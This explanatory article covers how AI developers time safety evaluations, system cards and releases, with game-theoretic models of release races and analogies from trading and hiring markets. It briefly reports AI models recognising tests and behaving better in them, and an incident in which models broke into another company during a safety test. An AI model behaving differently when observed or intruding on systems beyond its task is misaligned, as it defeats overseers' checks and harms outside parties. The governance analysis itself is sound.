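# Coordinated timing of AI safety evaluations and capability announcements

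## Why AI developers make claims before they are checked

In AI governance, coordinated timing means that competing developers test, publish or release their models on shared dates or after fixed waits, instead of whenever each is ready. These developers are the few companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and a handful of others) that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Around the release of a new model, they make capability announcements about what it can do, such as a test score or a solved problem, and safety claims that its risks are acceptable, with or without evidence. Often nobody outside the company has had the time or access to check either one.

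### Testing before release

At its simplest, an evaluation is a set of questions or scenarios that researchers give a model, plus their analysis of its responses. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), some evaluations measure what a model can do, while others look for bad behaviour such as lying or taking on work that nobody assigned. Developers also "red-team" their models, meaning that people try to provoke harmful outputs or get round the safeguards. Nearly all major developers were doing this by the end of 2024 (Pillay, 2024, *AI Models Are Getting Smarter. New Tests Are Racing to Catch Up*).

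The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of AI developers, describes a two-stage process run by internal teams. The teams first assess whether the model has a dangerous capability, and then whether the safeguards contain it. Outsiders may help at either stage "where appropriate", which in practice leaves the choice to the developer.

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, shows how the stages are connected. Under the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, a model reaches the "Critical" level for hacking if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real-world systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a high-level goal alone. OpenAI assessed Astra with automated benchmarks and expert judgement and put it at Critical. The company then published a safety overview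 describing its protections, which included stricter isolation, monitoring of the model's reasoning and actions, and an alignment evaluation that the model had to pass before internal use. The safety claim for Astra was therefore that its safeguards were good enough, which is much harder for outside readers to judge than a claim that the model was harmless.

Developers report all this in a system card, which Google calls a model card. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) describes these cards as providing essential information on a model's limitations, its safety performance and the measures taken against its risks. Cards can change after launch. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September and revised the section on alignment (whether the model acts as people intend) six days later, adding that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across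 settings. To its credit, OpenAI recorded the revision in a public change log, but anyone who relied on the card on launch day had fewer caveats.

### Who checks, and what "verified" means

Outside evaluators are government institutes, non-profits and firms that test models they did not build. Ten governments and blocs, including the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and Japan, belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which published the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026). The best-known non-profits include METR, which studies what models can do on their own, Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour, and SecureBio, which studies biological risk. One person interviewed by NPR estimated that there are a few dozen such organisations worldwide. As of September 2026, no law required developers to give any of them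 access, though the EU's AI Act recommends it.

From here on, a claim counts as verified if someone independent of the developer has checked it with enough access and time to discover whether it is false. Each of these conditions is hard to meet. On independence, METR has disclosed that it has a reason to stay on good terms with AI companies because it works with unreleased models and uses the companies' products for free. On access, SecureBio asks for a version of the model as close as possible to the public release, and for another without safety training, which shows what the model could do for someone who had defeated its safeguards.

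Verification also varies in strength. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define four levels of assurance and place the best current practice at the lowest. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible. So even a claim that an outsider has checked depends a good deal on what the company chose to show.

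Evaluators' access may be improving. OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators in November 2026, and Apollo Research is to place a team of six inside the company for four months. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the newsletter writer thezvi welcomed the arrangement but judged that it falls short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had pledged.

### Days instead of weeks

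In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its testing time from months to days. According to The Decoder's account of the report, *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, GPT-4 had six months of testing, while testers of the newer o3 model had days. Sources attributed this to OpenAI's wish to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. Some tests were also run on checkpoints, versions of a model saved during development, rather than on the final product. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models and that automation had made testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

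The reply about automation is partly right, since a day of automated testing covers more than a day of manual work, but automation helps outside evaluators less. In July 2026, evaluators told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*) that they were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. They often shared one connection to the model with other testers and soon hit its usage limits. An evaluator in that position cannot make up for a short window by running more tests at once.

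SecureBio's dated disclosures are better evidence than anonymous testimony. SecureBio had access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026. Its staff ran benchmarks, and three scientists spent about 22 hours in conversation with the models. They did not systematically test whether a determined user could get past the safeguards, so they could not tell how well the safeguards would work. SecureBio did not attribute this gap to the short access period. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, OpenAI switched off its biological content filters during the pre-release test of its next flagship model, and SecureBio examined the safeguards only after a limited release to trusted organisations on 26 June. The model then refused 66% of high-risk prompts, while the best models refuse over 90%.

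The window was even shorter for Astra. NPR reported that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days, and that SecureBio narrowed its assessment to fit but then received only four. That is far less than the 20 business days or more that an independent evaluation often needs, according to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for the conditions of outside testing. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another testing group, said other evaluators commonly get 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. GPT-4's six months and Astra's four days don't establish a trend, because the first figure describes a whole testing effort and the second describes one group's access.

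Evaluators put up with developers making claims before they are checked because developers grant access voluntarily and can withdraw it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". Developers also face pressure from one another. If a company waits a month for an outside report, a rival that doesn't wait can take the headlines and the customers. Moving earlier than one otherwise would because a rival might move first is called pre-emption, which the next section analyses formally. When pre-emption moves a whole market's dates earlier step by step, economists call it unravelling.

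Announcements also bunch together without any agreement between companies. *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026) recounts that Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026, and that OpenAI announced Astra's Critical rating within hours. OpenAI released Astra two days later. One such pair is not enough to show whether either company was reacting to the other. Oddly, OpenAI had no product to launch on 1 September and announced a danger rating. A statement that a model is the company's first at the Critical level for hacking is part of a safety disclosure, but it also announces an impressive capability. A calendar that covered only safety evaluations or only capability announcements would miss cases like this.

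### System cards that arrive late or not at all

Google released a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro in spring 2025 without a model card. On 2 April, a spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that Google had tested the model before release and that the documents were "forthcoming", but they had still not appeared a week later. The model had been out for weeks when Kahn and Nolan (2025) covered the card on 17 April in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, and a governance expert called the card "meager". A longer report appeared only in late June, according to Fortune (2025). In August, British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of a breach of trust.

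In its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), Google says it will publish a detailed technical report once per model family, after the family becomes generally available. Outsiders can therefore use a preview model before the full report is due. Any rule that ties a document to "release" has to specify whether that means the preview or general availability.

Other developers have similar gaps. In 2025, OpenAI published the card for its Deep Research model weeks late. That July, xAI released Grok 4 with no card at all, as Nolan (2025) reported; the company said it had run internal evaluations but gave no details. On 5 March 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and the stronger GPT-5.4 Pro, with a card for Thinking only. A forum post, *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, argues that Pro was probably the best model in the world for many tasks relevant to catastrophic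 risk, and that OpenAI had done the same at least once before, with GPT-5.2 Pro. The post concedes that OpenAI may have tested Pro privately, but considers it unlikely that any such tests were as thorough as the published tests of Thinking.

### Whether the published tests support the conclusion

A model card published on time can still make a weak argument. To conclude from a test score that the risks are acceptable, a developer has to say what score would have counted as dangerous and show that the testers got the best performance the model was capable of. A low score proves little if the model had poor tools or only one attempt.

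Many reports leave such details out. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared developers' reports on chemical and biological tests against STREAM, a list of reporting criteria. OpenAI's report on o3 met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, fully or in part, for one test and 8 of 22 for another. No test in the Gemini 2.5 Pro report met more than 5 of 19, and none in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 met more than 11 of 23. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025), Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues found that companies rarely test a model both with and without its safeguards, and argued that either result alone can mislead. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* argues that the 2026 card overstates how far outsiders could verify its contents.

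These criticisms concern how tests are reported, and a badly reported test may have been a good one. OpenAI responded in 2025 that it follows best practice and documents its methods openly. Some evaluators also defend the tests themselves. Conrad Stosz, who chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, the industry group behind AEF-1, told NPR that evaluation results are among the industry's best evidence on safety, though he called transparency "quite poor overall".

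### Three faults and three tools

A claim is premature if a developer makes it before the checking is finished, though it may well be true. A rule about timing addresses this problem directly, because delaying the claim leaves time to check it first.

An unchecked claim is one that no outsider ever tests, like xAI's statement about its internal evaluations of Grok 4. Waiting thirty days does not get such a claim checked if no outsider has access during that time.

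A false claim can remain uncorrected even after evaluators have had time to check it. Models increasingly recognise tests and may behave better in them, so an honest developer and an honest evaluator can both report good behaviour that disappears in ordinary use. More time won't help unless the evaluator uses it to build a better test. Even when evaluators find a problem, the developer may not correct it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, by Stephen Casper and colleagues, examined 179 outside findings of significant risk and found no specific and proportionate public response from the company to 154 of them. Companies may have fixed some of these problems quietly, but outsiders have no way to know.

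Three timing tools are easy to confuse. A common date is a single day on which all participants submit, publish or release their work. An embargo is an agreement to withhold a finished result until a stated date. A review period is a set time between giving a model to an outside examiner and releasing it, and it runs separately for each model.

When a review period should start and end is open to argument. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version shortly before release comes too late for harm that arises during development, such as the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a safety test. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes starting the wait earlier to address this problem. The developer would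 file a digital fingerprint of each checkpoint with an auditor and could then use that checkpoint only for safety testing for a fixed number of days, starting at 10 and perhaps rising to 90.

Suppose that developer A finishes a model on 1 March and developer B finishes one on 20 March. With a common release date of 1 April, examiners get 31 days with A's model and only 12 with B's. With a review period of 28 days (20 business days), A releases on 29 March and B on 17 April, so examiners get the same time with each model and A keeps its 19-day lead. An embargo on A's test scores until 1 April would keep them out of the news but would not by itself stop A from selling the model on 2 March.

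## What a common date or a waiting period changes in a release race

Whether a common date or a review period stops developers from rushing depends on what they gain by being first. Economists study this with pre-emption games, in which each player chooses when to make a single move. Waiting makes the move more valuable, but whoever moves first takes a larger share. Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole analysed the classic case in 1985, in which firms decide when to adopt a new technology.

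*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) applies the idea to AI releases and compares several ways of regulating them. The preprint has not been peer reviewed and is marked preliminary and incomplete on its first page. Two of its results conflict with its own algebra, but the errors are easy to repair, and the repaired model is useful for thinking about calendars.

### Two developers and one market

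Two firms start work at time 0. The quality of a model after t units of development is q(t) = 1 − e^(−γt), which climbs quickly at first and then levels off towards 1. With γ = 1, quality is 0.63 after one unit of time and 0.86 after two. A firm that releases at time t earns

e^(−rt) · q(t) · its market share.

With r = 0.1, each unit of delay reduces a firm's earnings by a little under 10%. The first firm to release gets a share α of the market, which Qi sets at 0.7, and the second gets the remaining 0.3. If they release together, each gets half. Each release also causes social harm of (1 − q)², which the firms ignore.

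A firm with no rival would wait until the percentage growth rate of quality fell to the discount rate, 10% per unit of time. That happens at ln((γ + r)/r)/γ, or 2.40 units. Quality is then 0.91, and the whole market is worth 0.715 after discounting.

If two rival firms both plan to release at 2.40, each expects half of 0.715, or 0.358. But a firm that releases a moment sooner gets 70% of almost the same amount, about 0.50. Its rival expects this and plans to release sooner still, so the dates keep moving earlier until leading is no better than following. A follower's rival has already released, so the follower can wait until 2.40 and earn 0.3 × 0.715 = 0.215. A leader earns the same 0.215 when the discounted value of the market is 0.307, which happens at about 0.38, when quality is only 0.32.

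Qi's second proposition has both firms releasing at 0.38. That can't be an equilibrium. Each firm would get half of 0.307, or 0.153, and either could do better by waiting until 2.40 for 0.215. Either could also do better by going an instant sooner, and for that reason Qi's own first lemma rules out any simultaneous release before 2.40. The outcome that fits the algebra is a staggered one, with one firm releasing at 0.38, the other at 2.40, and both earning 0.215. (Fudenberg and Tirole called this "rent equalization".)

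So the race brings the first release forward to 0.38, but it speeds up only one of the two firms. In November 2025, xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic released frontier models within about a week of one another, which Qi reads as a striking confirmation of simultaneous release. In the corrected model, a long gap follows the first release, so the cluster is evidence against that model. Perhaps a lead of a few days doesn't win 70% of the market, in which case following quickly is better than following late.

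### Whether waiting periods backfire

Qi ranks the possible rules by welfare, which here means the value to the market minus the harm, both discounted.

| Rule | Release date | Welfare, as Qi reports it |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum quality standard | 2.64 | 0.705 |
| Credible commitments by both firms | 2.40 | 0.702 |
| Tax equal to the harm | 0.78 | 0.109 |
| No rule | 0.38 | −0.587 |
| Mandatory delay of 0.19 | 0.38 | −1.144 |

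A minimum standard bans release until quality reaches the socially best level, about 0.93. Commitments do nearly as well if each firm publicly promises not to release before a set date, and if others can see and punish a breach. Without those conditions, firms ignore their promises. A tax makes firms take harm into account, but they still rush because the first mover still gets 70% of the market. The tax closes 54% of the welfare gap between no rule and the ideal.

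Qi concludes that governments should regulate quality rather than timing. But quality in the main model depends only on time spent, so, as Qi notes, a minimum standard amounts to a minimum development time. A ban on release before time 2.64 would do exactly as well. Standards do better only in an extension where quality improves unpredictably. Using dates alone has a real weakness there, because a developer that has had a few bad months can release whatever it has on the set date, while a standard would make it keep working.

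The last entry is the most surprising. Under a mandatory delay, a firm announces that its model is finished and then waits for a period Δ before release. It can't improve the model while it waits, because examiners need a fixed version. Qi argues that firms respond by announcing exactly Δ earlier. They would still release at 0.38, but with a model that has had less work. For a delay of 0.19, quality would fall from 0.32 to 0.17. If this were right, it would be a serious objection to every kind of review period.

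It doesn't survive a check. A firm that announces at time a under the delay earns

e^(−r(a+Δ)) · q(a) · share = e^(−rΔ) × [e^(−ra) · q(a) · share].

The part in brackets is what the firm would earn with no delay. The factor in front shrinks the leader's and follower's payoffs by the same proportion, so it doesn't affect which is larger. Firms therefore announce at 0.38, as before, and release at 0.38 + Δ with quality unchanged. In the appendix, Qi divides out e^(−rΔ) and notes that the condition reduces to the original one, but then states that the announcement comes Δ earlier, which doesn't follow.

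The formula for an earlier announcement does hold in the opposite case, where developers may keep improving the model while they wait. Then only the release date matters, so firms announce early and release at 0.38 with the same quality as without the rule. The wait affects release date and quality only if it is longer than 0.38, when it acts as an earliest release date. Qi claims instead that any such wait delays release and improves quality, and seems to have swapped the results for the two cases.

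If the model is frozen, a waiting period delays release without changing the product. The delay multiplies welfare by e^(−rΔ), which is 0.98 for the delay in the table, so Qi's −0.587 would become −0.576, far from −1.144. The −0.587 is itself doubtful because it assumes that both firms release at 0.38. Putting the staggered dates into Qi's welfare formula instead gives about +0.06.

Qi claims that delays backfire only when three conditions hold together: the AI model is frozen during the wait, competition is intense, and the reward for being first comes with the announcement instead of the release. If any of them fails, Qi allows that delays may help or make no difference. On the corrected algebra, firms don't announce earlier even when all three hold. Qi also says that a delay could be worthwhile if it sorted good AI models from bad ones. That is the whole purpose of a review period, but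 Qi's model leaves it out, since its examiners never find anything. The model therefore can't be used to judge whether a review is worth the wait. It shows only that a review period doesn't remove the reward for being first, so developers will rush to submit their AI models for review as they now rush to release them.

Competition can also move to announcements in a more ordinary way. If a developer can win customers and investors by describing a model weeks before anyone may use it, a rule that delays only the release gives developers a reason to announce sooner, even if they freeze their models no earlier. OpenAI published GPT-6 Astra's danger rating two days before the model's release, which suggests that developers can easily separate the two.

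### How far apart the dates must be

A common release date directly reduces the reward for being first, because firms that release together split the market evenly. But a release calendar has more than one date, and a firm can always aim for an earlier one. Qi doesn't analyse this case, but the paper's model extends to it easily.

Suppose a rule allows releases only on certain dates, one of which is 2.40. If both firms release on that date, each earns 0.358. A firm that releases on an earlier permitted date instead takes 70% of the market's value on that date. Releasing early is therefore more profitable if the market is worth more than 0.358/0.7 = 0.511, a value the market passes at about 0.81. To remove the incentive to release early, the previous permitted date must fall before 0.81, so the two dates must be at least about 1.6 units apart.

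| Earlier date (rounded) | Value of the whole market | Payoff to a firm that jumps alone | Payoff to each if both jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38 | 0.307 | 0.215 | 0.153 |
| 0.61 | 0.429 | 0.300 | 0.215 |
| 0.81 | 0.511 | 0.358 | 0.255 |
| 1.50 | 0.669 | 0.468 | 0.334 |

By comparison, a firm that waits gets 0.358 if its rival also waits and 0.215 if its rival jumps. With dates at 1.50 and 2.40, each firm does better by jumping whatever the other does, so both jump and get 0.334 instead of the 0.358 they would get by waiting. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and a calendar with dates this close together would not prevent it.

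The gap between dates has to be long because the market's value is nearly flat near its peak. Between 1.50 and 2.40 the value rises by only 7%, while going first raises a firm's share from 50% to 70%. Even a small advantage makes an early release tempting. If the first mover got only 55% of the market, the dates would still have to be about 1.0 unit apart. At 60% the gap is 1.3, and at 90% it is nearly 1.9. More developers require a longer gap, because each gets a smaller share when all release together. If the first mover's share stays at 70%, three firms need a gap of about 2.0 and five need about 2.2.

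The model doesn't fix its unit of time, so the gap in months depends on how long a unit is. If r is an ordinary discount rate of 10% a year, one unit is a year and the dates would be 19 months apart, far longer than the few months that now separate a developer's flagship releases. If quality levels off faster, so that a unit is only three months, the gap is nearly five months. Shorter gaps might hold in practice because developers release repeatedly. A lead in one round may last only until the rival's next model, and rivals can retaliate in later rounds. The figures are too rough to set a calendar by, but they suggest that monthly dates are unlikely to hold.

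These results depend on the value of α, which Qi set to 0.7 for illustration. A commentary in Lawfare argues that AI products have few of the network effects that keep a first mover ahead, and that rivals quickly copy what a leader learns. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) lists reasons to expect a larger advantage: user data improves the product, a strong model helps to build the next one, and customers find it hard to switch. Economists have measured the reward for being first in science, as a later section describes, but that is a different market. Even an advantage of 55% to 45% requires a gap of a whole unit, so closely spaced dates would work only if those who doubt the first-mover advantage are almost entirely right.

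In the rows between 0.61 and 0.81, a firm does best to match the move it expects from its rival, whether that is waiting or jumping. Waiting is the better choice regardless of what the rival does only when the earlier date falls before 0.61 (a gap of about 1.8).

Choi and colleagues find the same pattern in a model where nobody is sure the technology is safe. Each firm can launch now, or test privately and launch later. In their simplest case the tests catch every flaw, so the two firms would earn the most jointly by waiting. Suppose each firm's technology has a 55% chance of being unsafe, liability for an accident equals the profit from a safe product, and the two firms' risks have a correlation of 0.5. Launching early then loses 0.10 on average, or 0.05 each if both firms launch and split the market. If an early entrant keeps 70% of the market, the gain from entering first is about 0.065.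 This is too little to justify launching alone but enough to justify joining a rival, so "both wait" and "both rush" are each stable. Choi and colleagues call "both rush" a race driven by fear of missing out. If the early entrant keeps 90%, the gain is 0.13 and each firm rushes whatever its rival does.

If firms rush only because they expect others to, a common date that each firm expects the others to keep may be enough, since no firm then gains by breaking it. If a firm gains by rushing whatever the others do, a published calendar changes nothing unless the firm would lose more by breaking it than it would gain from the lead.

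Choi and colleagues also identify the opposite problem, in which a firm delays its launch to see whether its rival's product causes harm. This may happen when private tests are weak and the technologies are similar. A common date ends this free-riding, but it also prevents firms from learning from a rival's launch before their own.

### Stock trading in tenths of a second

Finance has a detailed proposal for using common times instead of a race. On most stock exchanges, a computer handles orders one by one as they arrive. When public news moves the price of one security, offers to trade a related one at the old price briefly stay open. The fastest trader accepts them while whoever posted them tries to cancel. Everyone has the same information, so speed alone determines who profits.

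Faster technology does not eliminate the profits from speed, so traders keep spending on it, according to the slides *A Market Design Perspective HFT Debate*. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) proposes that exchanges collect orders and process them together in an auction at a single price, for example every tenth of a second (every second in the 2013 draft). Two traders who react to the same news would then enter the same auction, and the one who offers the better price would win.

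The cost of the race was hard to measure because ordinary trading data include only the winners. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, used messages to the exchange, which include failed attempts to trade or cancel. According to NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*, their sample covers 2.2 billion messages to the London Stock Exchange over 43 trading days in 2015. They found about one race a minute for each large stock. Races typically lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second and made up about a fifth of trading volume. The average race was worth only half a price tick, the smallest step by which a price can move, but they put the worldwide total at around $5 billion a year. They estimate that a market design without these races would cut the cost of liquidity, roughly what investors pay to trade at once,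 by 17%.

Exchanges nevertheless have little reason to adopt the auctions. According to a summary of a talk by Budish, published on the website of the investment firm a16z crypto, modern exchanges make their money from data and speed, not from trading fees. An exchange that made speed worthless would lose part of its income. An AI calendar run by the developers themselves would create the same conflict, because the most influential developers are likely to be those that expect to finish first.

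Trading deadlines a tenth of a second apart are separated by at least 10,000 times the length of a typical trading race, so a deadline hardly ever falls between two traders who react to the same news. AI developers' leads are much longer relative to any plausible gap between release dates. If two developers finish 19 days apart, release dates come every 90 days, and finishing times are unrelated to the calendar, a date falls between them about one time in five. The faster developer then gets a lead of 90 days instead of 19. If the prize is a fixed share for whoever is first, as in Qi's model, the calendar still cuts the reward for speed by about four-fifths. If the prize grows in proportion to the lead, the calendar doesn't reduce the average reward, because a one-in-five chance of a 90-day lead is worth about as much as a certain lead of 19 days. The calendar also gives a developer that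 is running slightly late a strong reason to skip its last tests to make the date.

Exchanges can also enforce their own timetable because they process every order they receive and can hold orders until the auction, whereas AI developers control their own releases.

### Keeping to the date and believing a warning

One developer that waits alone achieves little. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents an illustrative model in which three racing labs get through a dangerous period of rapid AI progress in 18 months. A common rule on research would stretch this to 69 months. Restraint by a single lab doesn't slow the race, because the others still gain as much from speed. When Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026, its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said, according to Qi, that holding back alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" if rivals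 carried on.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both said in January 2026 that they would favour a pause if every competitor paused too, according to *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026). Amodei added that such a deal would be very hard to enforce. Fudenberg and Koh study firms that decide when to stop developing a technology whose advance could bring disaster for everyone. If each firm learns immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond the point where the extra profit no longer justifies the extra risk. If they find out slowly enough, both may carry on for ever, because a firm that stops gains nothing from a rival that hasn't noticed.

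The outcome also depends on how much the firms trust each other. If each thinks its rival will probably never stop, both race until disaster strikes. At moderate levels of trust, they may either stop at once or race to the end. Faster detection can do harm in that case, because it gives each firm a reason to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself.

Release dates are easier to police than a halt in development because a public launch is visible within minutes. Quieter launches, such as the limited release of GPT-5.6 Sol, are harder to see, and a developer could also use a new model internally for months. A calendar that covered only public launches would preserve much of the advantage of being early.

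If a developer finds a serious danger shortly before a common date and asks everyone to postpone, its rivals may suspect that it is just behind schedule. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, analyses this kind of distrust. In the model, two labs each have a private warning system, and each decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. Because a lab that acts could lose its place in the race, both wait for too high a level of risk before acting, and they fail to act together even when the warnings are compelling. The paper calls this a hysteresis trap, after systems that stay in an old state when conditions have changed.

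An actual accident might not end the deadlock either. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a 2025 model of a race in which the loser gets almost nothing, suggests that a limited disaster would raise fears but not slow developers down unless it led governments to change the payoffs, for instance by making developers liable for harm.

In the early-warning model, a lab that discloses selectively to make a danger look worse weakens trust in all the evidence that the labs share. A common date for test results could help if every developer had to report the same tests, since none could choose which findings to show or when. But simultaneous reports may still be slanted. In the paper, a warning is credible only if the rival receiving it is nearly able to verify the evidence itself.

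## Agreed hiring dates for young doctors and law clerks

American hospitals were trying to agree on common hiring dates by the 1920s, and federal judges by the late 1970s. An employer who hires slightly sooner than its rivals gets a better choice of students, much as an AI developer who releases slightly sooner may get a larger share of the market. *Jumping the Gun* (Roth and Xing, 1994) described several dozen markets with this problem, including those for Japanese university graduates, clinical psychologists and teams for American college football's post-season games. In several job markets, employers signed contracts two years before the work began.

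### How hiring dates unravel

Suppose hospitals A and B want the same student, who graduates in May. A hospital that hires her in May has seen her full record and values the hire at 100. That value falls by 5 for each month earlier she is hired, because the hospital knows less about her and is more likely to make a mistake.

If both hospitals make their offers in May, each has an even chance of hiring the student and can expect 50. If A instead makes its offer in April and demands an immediate answer, and she accepts, A gets 95 and B gets nothing. B expects this and moves to April too, which leaves each with half of 95. The same reasoning then moves the offers to March and earlier. A hospital stops gaining by moving another month earlier only when the hire is worth 10, which happens 18 months before graduation. At that point each hospital can expect 5 instead of 50. Both would prefer to return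 to May, but a hospital that did so alone would lose the student to the other.

This works only if the student says yes. She may prefer B, but in April she doesn't know whether B will want her, and if she refuses A she could end up with neither. In *The Origins, History, and Design of the Resident Match*, Roth quotes a medical student from the late 1930s who said there were "very few men who have the conceit to pass up a very good appointment" for the chance of a better one later.

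Roth and Xing found that many markets follow a similar course. Hiring dates drift earlier until employers can hardly tell the candidates apart. Then an association sets a common date. Some employers ignore it, and even where most observe it, offers and answers pile up in the last hours before the deadline. Some markets then abandon the date, and hiring drifts earlier again. Others use a central clearing house to match candidates with employers. In a few of these, employers then compete for candidates before the clearing house does its matching, for instance by recruiting students for summer jobs that serve as long interviews.

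Employers can race to hire early even when they are able to compete on pay. Fixed salaries could explain the race for law clerks, but they don't explain the one among large law firms. The largest Wall Street firms raised average starting salaries by nearly a quarter in 1986, and by then some students had offers of summer jobs at law firms before they had started law school. A powerful organiser may not be able to stop this kind of race either. The National Collegiate Athletic Association had considerable power over college football, but it gave up trying to enforce a date for inviting teams to the post-season games.

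### Hospitals and the 1945 embargo

Hospitals began to offer internships around 1900, and had more places than graduates to fill them. *The Evolution of the Labor Market for Medical Interns and Residents* (Roth, 1984) describes the resulting race to appoint interns earlier as a prisoner's dilemma. In the mid-1920s, Presbyterian Hospital in New York announced that it would wait until April to appoint its interns and hoped that others would do the same, but it soon gave up. By 1939 hospitals made most of their appointments around Christmas of the final year of medical school, and by 1944 they made them at the start of the second-to-last year, two full years before the internship began.

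The medical schools stopped the drift toward earlier hiring in 1945 by agreeing to withhold transcripts and letters of reference until the end of the third year. Hospitals couldn't judge candidates without these documents, so they waited. In subsequent years the schools released the documents even later, and hospitals made their appointments later too.

The schools could do this because they were not competing to hire. Early hiring disrupted their students' final year, and no school gained from it. But the schools had to act together. A year earlier, the New York schools had tried an embargo alone, and quickly dropped it when they found that hospitals in two neighbouring cities were filling all their places with students from elsewhere.

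AI has no obvious equivalent of the medical schools, since each developer holds its own model and test results. An outside evaluator would be in a position similar to the schools' only if customers refused to buy a model without the evaluator's report.

### From ten days to no time at all

The embargo fixed the date on which hospitals could start hiring, so they began competing to finish first. A student with an offer from her third-choice hospital and a place on the waiting list at her second choice wanted to delay her answer as long as possible. If she then declined the offer, the hospital's next candidates had often accepted other offers. Hospitals therefore pressed for shorter deadlines.

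Students had ten days to answer hospitals' offers in 1945 and a week in 1946, when a representative of the American Hospital Association reported that as many as 25% of hospitals broke the rules. For 1949, the medical schools' association proposed that hospitals send their offers by telegram at 12:01 a.m. on 15 November and let students reply by noon. The hospitals rejected twelve hours as too long, and the final agreement required no waiting period. The 1950 rules gave students twelve hours and forbade hospitals and students to telephone each other during that time. According to Roth, hospitals had been phoning students to demand immediate answers, and some students had panicked and accepted posts well down their lists.

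The common date let hospitals see more of each student's record before hiring, as its designers wanted, but students had no more chance than before to compare offers.

### The central match

After a trial run, the medical associations moved to a central match for internships starting in 1952. Students and hospitals still arranged their own interviews, but then each side sent a ranked list to a central office. Under the procedure that the office adopted, each hospital in effect makes offers to the students at the top of its list. Each student holds on to the best offer so far and rejects the others, and hospitals with unfilled places go on to the next names. The offers become final only when no hospital has another to make. (Since 1998 the students have, in effect, made the offers.)

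The result is what economists call stable, meaning that no student and hospital would both rather have each other than the partners they got. This removes most of the gain from signing early. Suppose a hospital offers a student a job before the match. If a hospital she likes better would take her, she should wait. If none would, she will get this one through the match anyway, as long as it ranks her high enough. But she doesn't know in advance which is true, so a nervous student may still sign early.

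The details of the procedure matter. In the first version, a student who named a more ambitious first choice could lose a place at his second-choice hospital, even if that hospital ranked him among its first choices. Students objected, and the organisers replaced the procedure before using it for real. Participation was voluntary, and over 95% of eligible students and hospitals took part in the first years.

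Britain provided a natural experiment in the 1960s, when each region of the National Health Service designed its own match. Edinburgh and Cardiff ended up with stable procedures, which stopped the drift toward earlier hiring. Birmingham, Newcastle and Sheffield used unstable ones, and doctors and hospitals learned to make private deals before the match. Roth and Xing report that by the time those schemes closed, the two sides had arranged up to 80% of positions in advance. Two small schemes, at Cambridge and the London Hospital, survived even though their procedures could produce unstable results. Roth has suggested that this was partly because the participants in such small markets had to keep dealing with one another. The few companies that build frontier AI also have to keep dealing with one another.

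The American match is still running, although residents brought an antitrust suit against it in 2002 (The Sheriff of Sodium, *The Match, Part 5*, 2021).

### Judges who hire by noon

Law clerks are recent graduates who assist judges, and a clerkship with a prominent judge can lead to the Supreme Court or an academic career. In the 1950s, judges hired clerks at the end of the third and final year of law school. By about 1990, many were making offers in February or March of the second year.

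Judges have tried many times to stop the early hiring of law clerks. In 1982, a committee of the Judicial Conference, the federal courts' policy-making body, recommended that interviews begin in September of the third year of law school, but set no enforceable date for offers. Many judges complied, but a substantial number didn't, and the effort collapsed. Later attempts to agree on April or July deadlines failed for the same reason.

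The most ambitious attempt of that period set a hiring time of noon on 1 May 1990. Most of the regional appeals courts adopted some version of it, but three refused. The judges couldn't agree to give students 24 hours to reply, so they settled on one hour. A few judges telephoned early, and the students they called then rang the judges they preferred. Patricia Wald, a judge on the appeals court in Washington, D.C., who supported reform, wrote that virtually all the bidding there was over by 12:15. In a survey afterwards, 52 of 65 judges said applicants they wanted to interview had taken a clerkship before noon.

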